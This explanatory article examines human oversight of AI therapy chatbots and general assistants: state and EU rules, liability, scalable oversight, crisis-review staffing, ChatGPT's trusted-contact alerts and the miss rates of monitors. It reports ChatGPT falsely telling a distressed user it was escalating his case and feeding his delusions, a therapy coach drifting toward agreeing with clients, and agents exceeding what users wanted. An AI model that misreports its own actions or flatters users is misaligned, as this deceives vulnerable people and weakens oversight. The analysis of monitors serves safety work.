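The EU's AI Act is more specific about what overseers need. It classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that requires outside assessment, which probably includes most chatbots sold as treatment for a mental illness. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

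The EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to read every output. But a service would probably violate the Act if it sent transcripts to a clinician who had no power to pause the chatbot. Under the original timetable, the Act's oversight duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed delaying and loosening them.

### Which rules a sample would satisfy

| Rule | What it asks for | Would reading a sample be enough? |
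|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Approval of each AI-drafted plan or recommendation; responsibility for all outputs | No, and AI may not talk therapeutically with clients |
| Nevada | An accuracy check of all AI-produced session notes and billing records | No, and clinicians may not use AI in direct care |
| Utah | Therapists involved in development and review; a real-time response to acute danger | For the reviews, but not for acute danger |
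| American Psychological Association | Consent, critical evaluation, responsibility for decisions | Unclear |
| FDA discussion paper | Nothing binding; suggests clinician review of a sample | Yes, as one of several checks |
| EU AI Act | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | Only if they can also step in during use |

"Full responsibility" for all outputs need not mean a duty to read them all. Psychologists already answer for trainees most of whose sessions they never see, but they have few trainees and can stop one at any time. A clinician who took full responsibility for a chatbot would need a similar limit on how much they supervise and the power to stop the chatbot at any time.

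### Who should answer for harm

In October 2026, healthcare provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A telehealth lobby group also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

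Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, had taken a similar position at the FDA meeting. He said developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm, although misuse by others complicates this. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said liability usually falls on the organisations that deploy AI, because technology companies have no malpractice system.

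Others want a licensed person to answer for care. Chick argued at the meeting that the human in the loop should always be a licensed clinician. Nevada's social workers' association, NASW-NV, explains in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it campaigned for the law because AI platforms were offering "therapy" without credentials or accountability. A licensing board can investigate a clinician and take away their licence, but it has no such power over software. Patients might also struggle to hold a company to account. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the committee that companies could use FDA authorisation as a shield against people their products had harmed.

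An American Medical Association issue brief assigns distinct duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). This division fits the ways therapy tools fail. If an AI coach sides with clients in every argument, only the developer can fix it. If an alert waits 16 hours because nobody was on shift, the service is at fault. A clinician who reads about a suicide plan and does nothing should be held responsible.

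Blame is much harder to assign when a clinician misses one message in the seventieth transcript of the day. The clinician had the transcript and the authority to act, but the employer set the pace, and the developer may have launched a riskier tool because a clinician would be checking it.

### Responsibility without the means to prevent harm

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers.

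Ben Green extended the criticism to the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look safe enough to use. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that the oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A therapy service could do this by publishing the share of planted errors its clinicians catch, along with their caseloads.

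Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people who oversee automated decisions do more than catch errors. They can also explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, and answer for what happened. The paper therefore argues that the law should specify which of these jobs the overseer must do and make sure they can do it. A clinician who misses a subtle mistake in a transcript can still phone a frightened patient. Clinicians also have a professional reason to refuse an unsafe caseload, though refusing is risky if their employer can easily replace them.

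This reply is persuasive only if the rules give clinicians the means to supervise as well as the duty. The EU's requirements for authority and support partly meet this condition, but none of the three state laws limits how many patients or alerts one clinician can be responsible for. A state could make the company liable for harm when it assigns a clinician more alerts than they have time to answer. A licensed person would still be in charge of the care, and the company would have a financial reason to hire enough clinicians.

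## What therapy supervision teaches about overseeing general assistants

Many people who talk to software about their mental health use a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, rather than an AI therapy tool. No clinician is responsible for these conversations, and the companies that run the assistants handle far more of them than any therapy service does. AI safety researchers study the wider problem as scalable oversight, which covers methods for using limited human judgment to supervise AI whose output is too plentiful or too difficult to check directly.

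### Too much to read, or too hard to judge

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" in a 2016 paper for the problem of training a system when people can practically check only a little of what it does. Later research has concentrated on work that people can't judge reliably even when they have time to read it. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, on the theory that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out should be easier than finding it alone. In "sandwiching" experiments, people without expertise answer hard questions with an AI model's help, and experts then check how well they did.

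A service with too many transcripts to read can sample them, sort them by risk or hire more readers, but it needs a different remedy if its readers can't tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, a reviewer might read every line of a long computer program written by a general assistant and still miss a flaw.

The main problem in overseeing AI therapy tools is the volume of conversations, and Scult and colleagues use "scalable oversight" mainly to mean handling that volume. Grow Therapy's clinicians could recognise that the coach was siding with clients once they had read enough conversations. But transcripts sometimes leave out facts that a clinician needs and could not infer even with more skill, such as whether the client's friend really behaved badly or whether the client felt better a month later.

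### Limbic's comparison with human therapists

Difficulty could become the larger problem if AI tools become better at therapy than the clinicians who supervise them. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested how close AI tools are to this in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*. The 227 participants had live, unscripted therapy with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with the "Limbic Layer", software that adds clinical reasoning. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3.

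Twenty-two expert clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which covers skills such as setting an agenda, understanding the patient and helping them examine a thought. The scale has 11 items worth up to 6 points each, and the conventional threshold for competence is 40 out of 66.

According to Limbic's summary, models with the Limbic Layer scored 43% higher on average than the same models without it. The company also reports that 74.3% of AI-powered sessions scored higher than the top 10% of human ones, which presumably means they exceeded a score that only a tenth of human sessions reached. If the three groups were of equal size, about eight human sessions reached that score. Participants themselves rated the AI and the human therapists about equally.

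Limbic says its own team of ten researchers led the study. The company sells the technology, so a replication by an outside group would be very valuable.

These results assume that clinicians can judge AI therapy, so they don't show that it has become too difficult for clinicians to judge. Someone may well recognise a better session than they could conduct. But the clinicians' and participants' ratings differed, so the two groups were probably responding to different things, and neither rating measures recovery. In the earlier randomised trial of Limbic Care, users improved no more than people with a digital workbook.

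Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. About 52% of those with the most exposure to the Limbic Layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The app uses the layer most during structured therapy exercises, so people with high exposure had also done more of the exercises and may have been more motivated to begin with.

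It is therefore not clear that therapy has the difficulty problem yet, but the usual test of competence may stop being useful before it does. If most AI sessions score near the top of a scale designed for human therapists, a high score no longer helps a supervisor find the bad ones. The scale also rates one session at a time, so it could miss gradual changes like the one in Grow Therapy's coach, which drifted towards the client's view as its memory of earlier messages grew. Supervisors would then have to rely more on whether patients get better, which therapy services measure but general assistants do not.

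### 1.8 million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. At the same rate, 1.8 million people would have such conversations each week, or about three every second.

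This figure is rough. OpenAI warns that its estimate could change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when cases are so rare. The number would be 600,000 if the true rate were a third as high, and 3.6 million if it were twice as high. The 1.2 billion may also include people who use only the company's other products.

The table shows the number of staff needed to respond if each person does 30 hours of casework a week. The last row assumes a detector that wrongly flags 1% of all other users each week.

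| Task | Time for each | Hours a week | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the worrying messages of 1.8 million people | 5 minutes | 150,000 | 5,000 |
| Try to reach and help 1.8 million people | 45 minutes | 1.35 million | 45,000 |
| Dismiss 12 million false alerts | 5 minutes | 1 million | 33,000 |

The American crisis line 988 has more than 200 centres. If they all had the average staff of those in the survey described earlier, they would employ about 7,000 counsellors. Calling every ChatGPT user with signs of suicidal planning would take more than six times as many counsellors, speaking dozens of languages, and that estimate doesn't allow for night shifts or people who don't answer.

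The false alerts would cost nearly as much as the calls. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 instead of one in 100 would cut the false alerts to 1.2 million a week, but it would probably miss more people. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off.

Psychosis and mania are emergencies too. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of them, which would be another 840,000 people, though some will be in both groups. No plausible number of clinicians could contact them all, so a company has to decide which few cases a human handles and what software does for everyone else.

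### What ChatGPT does about distress

When a user of a general assistant shows signs of distress, software responds first. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which spend longer on each reply and, the company says, apply safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT also displays local crisis lines, encourages users to contact people they trust, and is trained to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

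OpenAI notifies other people in a few cases. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can get a notice when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) promised something similar for adults, and the feature arrived in May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

- The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
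- If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
- A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, with the aim of doing so within an hour.
- If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. It includes no details of the chat.

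A person therefore approves every notice before it goes out, which is a narrow form of in-the-loop review. OpenAI can staff this review because the feature is optional. If one in 100 of the 1.8 million people had a trusted contact, reviewers would have 18,000 cases a week. At ten minutes per case, they would need about 100 full-time staff.

OpenAI may have trouble with smaller numbers than that. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. This may not be the team that handles trusted contacts. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of reviewers, how many notices they send, or how often they meet the one-hour target.

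Outside tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents have had poor results. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers posing as teenagers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. None of these accounts triggered an alert to the parent account; only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. ChatGPT also failed to refer testers to crisis help in more than one in four cases where the institute thought it should have.

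Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two alerts from 450 prompts is also less damning than it sounds, since many prompts came from the same accounts and some may not have called for an alert. Waiting for a history of worrying messages may be a sensible way to reduce false alarms. But parents would probably expect a plain statement about suicide to trigger an alert, even if they had linked the account only the day before. The institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests.

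### What a general assistant lacks

When Grow Therapy's software detects a crisis, it notifies a therapist who knows the client. A general assistant has no treating clinician to notify. If it instead alerts a friend or parent the user has nominated, that person can visit, which a distant clinician can't, but may not know what to say. People with nobody to nominate, who may need help most, get no benefit from this feature.

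A general assistant and its user also have no agreed purpose. When a therapy chatbot arranges home delivery for a patient who fears supermarkets, a reviewer can see a mistake, because the patient came to overcome panic attacks. If the same person asks ChatGPT to order groceries, the reviewer sees only an assistant following a request. Even if the user mentions the fear in passing, they may only want help with shopping.

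A supervisor in stepped care would eventually notice that the patient's scores had stopped improving. Users of general assistants don't complete a PHQ-9 every fortnight, and most would find it strange to be asked. Companies can see whether people come back, but a person who is getting worse may come back more often. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and high use by that group would not be evidence that ChatGPT was helping them.

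Consent and privacy also differ. Sona's participants gave contact details and were told in advance that a clinician might phone. Someone who opens ChatGPT to rewrite a cover letter and ends up describing suicidal thoughts has accepted the terms of use but probably hasn't meaningfully agreed to a call from a stranger. Grow Therapy allows only designated staff and the client's own therapist to access individual conversations. A general assistant's records also contain details of people's work, finances and relationships, so reading them at random intrudes on many users who never sought care.

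Therapy tools and general assistants also share users. Scult and colleagues concede that a client whose coaching tool has paused could switch to a general assistant, though in their experience clients value the supervised tool. A therapy service that interrupts too readily may therefore send people in distress to a chatbot that alerts nobody, and the service would still count the interruption as a success.

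### Checking the monitor as well as the chatbot

A company that reviews only its assistant's replies will not find out that its alerts fail. Grow Therapy's clinicians read the conversations its safety model had interrupted and discovered that the model was treating panic as a crisis. The company now also runs simulated conversations to check whether the software escalates low-risk cases by mistake. The test of ChatGPT's parental alerts checked for the opposite error, using conversations that should have set off an alert.

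Anyone can test a tool with invented accounts, including people the company doesn't pay. But testers write the messages they expect from a troubled teenager, and real users may be vaguer. Companies can check real conversations with a second detector, as Slingshot AI did for Ash, but the second detector will probably miss some of the same messages as the first.

To find those misses, clinicians have to review a random sample of unflagged conversations. A few hundred are enough to put a rough upper limit on a therapy tool's rate of poor replies, but they would show almost nothing about how a general assistant replies to people in crisis. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so 10,000 random messages would include about five. To find 300, clinicians would have to read about 600,000.

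A company can reduce this by having software flag conversations about feelings, health or relationships, and having clinicians read a larger share of those. Clinicians would still need to read some of the rest, because a suicidal user may ask for help putting their affairs in order, which the software could mistake for routine paperwork.

The company could sample only users who agree to share their data, as Slingshot AI did, although those who refuse may talk about different things. Removing names before review would help protect users, but not those who have described their lives in detail.

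### Following an alert until someone gets help

OpenAI's one-hour target covers the time until a reviewer looks at the case. The contact might then see the message immediately or the next morning, and might call, text or decide not to interfere. Sona's clinicians usually tried to call within minutes, yet most of the people who triggered an alert never spoke to them. A company that measured only its own response time would miss cases where nobody reached the user.

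The notice to a trusted contact could include a link for reporting whether they had reached the person, and ChatGPT could ask the user a few days later whether anyone had been in touch and whether it had helped. Some people would not answer, and the answers would be sensitive records. Still, the company would learn more from a few answers than from a count of notices sent. To learn which notices work, it could randomly vary the wording or the timing of a reminder without withholding the notice from anyone.

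Without this kind of follow-up, a promise of escalation can be empty. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of the transcripts and reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review at OpenAI. An assistant's own statement that a human will review a case is therefore not evidence that one will.

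As in a therapy service, the number of reviewers has to depend on how many alerts arrive and how quickly someone needs to respond. But a general assistant can gain millions of users in a month, much faster than anyone can train reviewers. The share of cases reviewers reach within an hour is a better measure than their average response time, because quick responses on a quiet morning can keep the average at an hour even when people wait four hours at night.

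### Testing the people who approve

Doctors in experiments often accepted software's mistakes, so a company should test its reviewers with planted cases, as a therapy service could. Reviewers of trusted-contact notices would need cases of users in danger, whom they should flag, and cases of novelists or worried friends, whom they should not.

Planted cases only work if experts agree on the right answers. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether ChatGPT responses were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the responses were desirable, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if 80% were. Planted cases should therefore be ones on which several clinicians agree, although that leaves out the borderline cases where reviewers most need practice.

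AI agents offer a way to test whether approval also becomes a habit outside medicine. An agent carries out tasks on a computer, such as editing files or running commands, and many agents ask the user's permission before a step that could do damage. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company called the danger approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

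A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests were probably harmless, just as many of the drug warnings that doctors override are unimportant. Stronger evidence would come from planting a harmful request among the ordinary ones and seeing whether people approved it more readily after the hundredth request than after the tenth.

In Anthropic's records of Claude Code use, new users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to shift from approving each step (in-the-loop review) to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong (on-the-loop oversight).

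That may be a good use of their attention. A programmer can often see within minutes that code doesn't run, and has a strong reason to notice. Someone who reviews a stranger's conversation may never learn what happened next, so experience alone is less likely to teach them when to step in.

### Publishing what the system misses

OpenAI reported an estimated 65% reduction in ChatGPT responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Readers can't tell from this how many poor responses remain. If 20% had fallen short before, 7% still would, but if only 2% had, the figure would now be 0.7%. For 1.8 million people a week, assuming each receives one response in such a conversation, that means either 126,000 poor responses or 12,600.

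OpenAI does give absolute results for a set of difficult test conversations about suicide. Automated scoring rated the updated GPT-5 model as compliant 91% of the time and the previous version 77%. The company deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% failure rate will overstate how often the model failed in ordinary use. The rate also covers only the model's replies. A user or regulator would also need to know what share of people in danger the detector finds, what share of those cases a human reviews in time, and what share end with someone reaching the person.

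Scult and colleagues advise clinicians to ask companies how often humans review conversations, how they choose which ones to review, and what happens when they find a problem. The same questions are worth asking about general assistants. But Grow Therapy's own paper doesn't report the sensitivity of its safety model, which shows that a company can describe its procedures in detail without revealing how well they work.

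Anthropic has published a miss rate for software that can approve Claude Code's actions in place of the user. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the software failed to stop it in 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, but a user can still weigh that risk before turning the feature on.

Companies would have reasons to make their miss rates look better than they are. They could test on obvious cases, or define a crisis so narrowly that vague messages no longer count as misses. A published miss rate is therefore useful only if the company also explains how it defined a case and how it found the ones its software missed. Outside testers can check part of this with invented users, but only the company can sample real conversations, so it would have to let an independent clinician read them.
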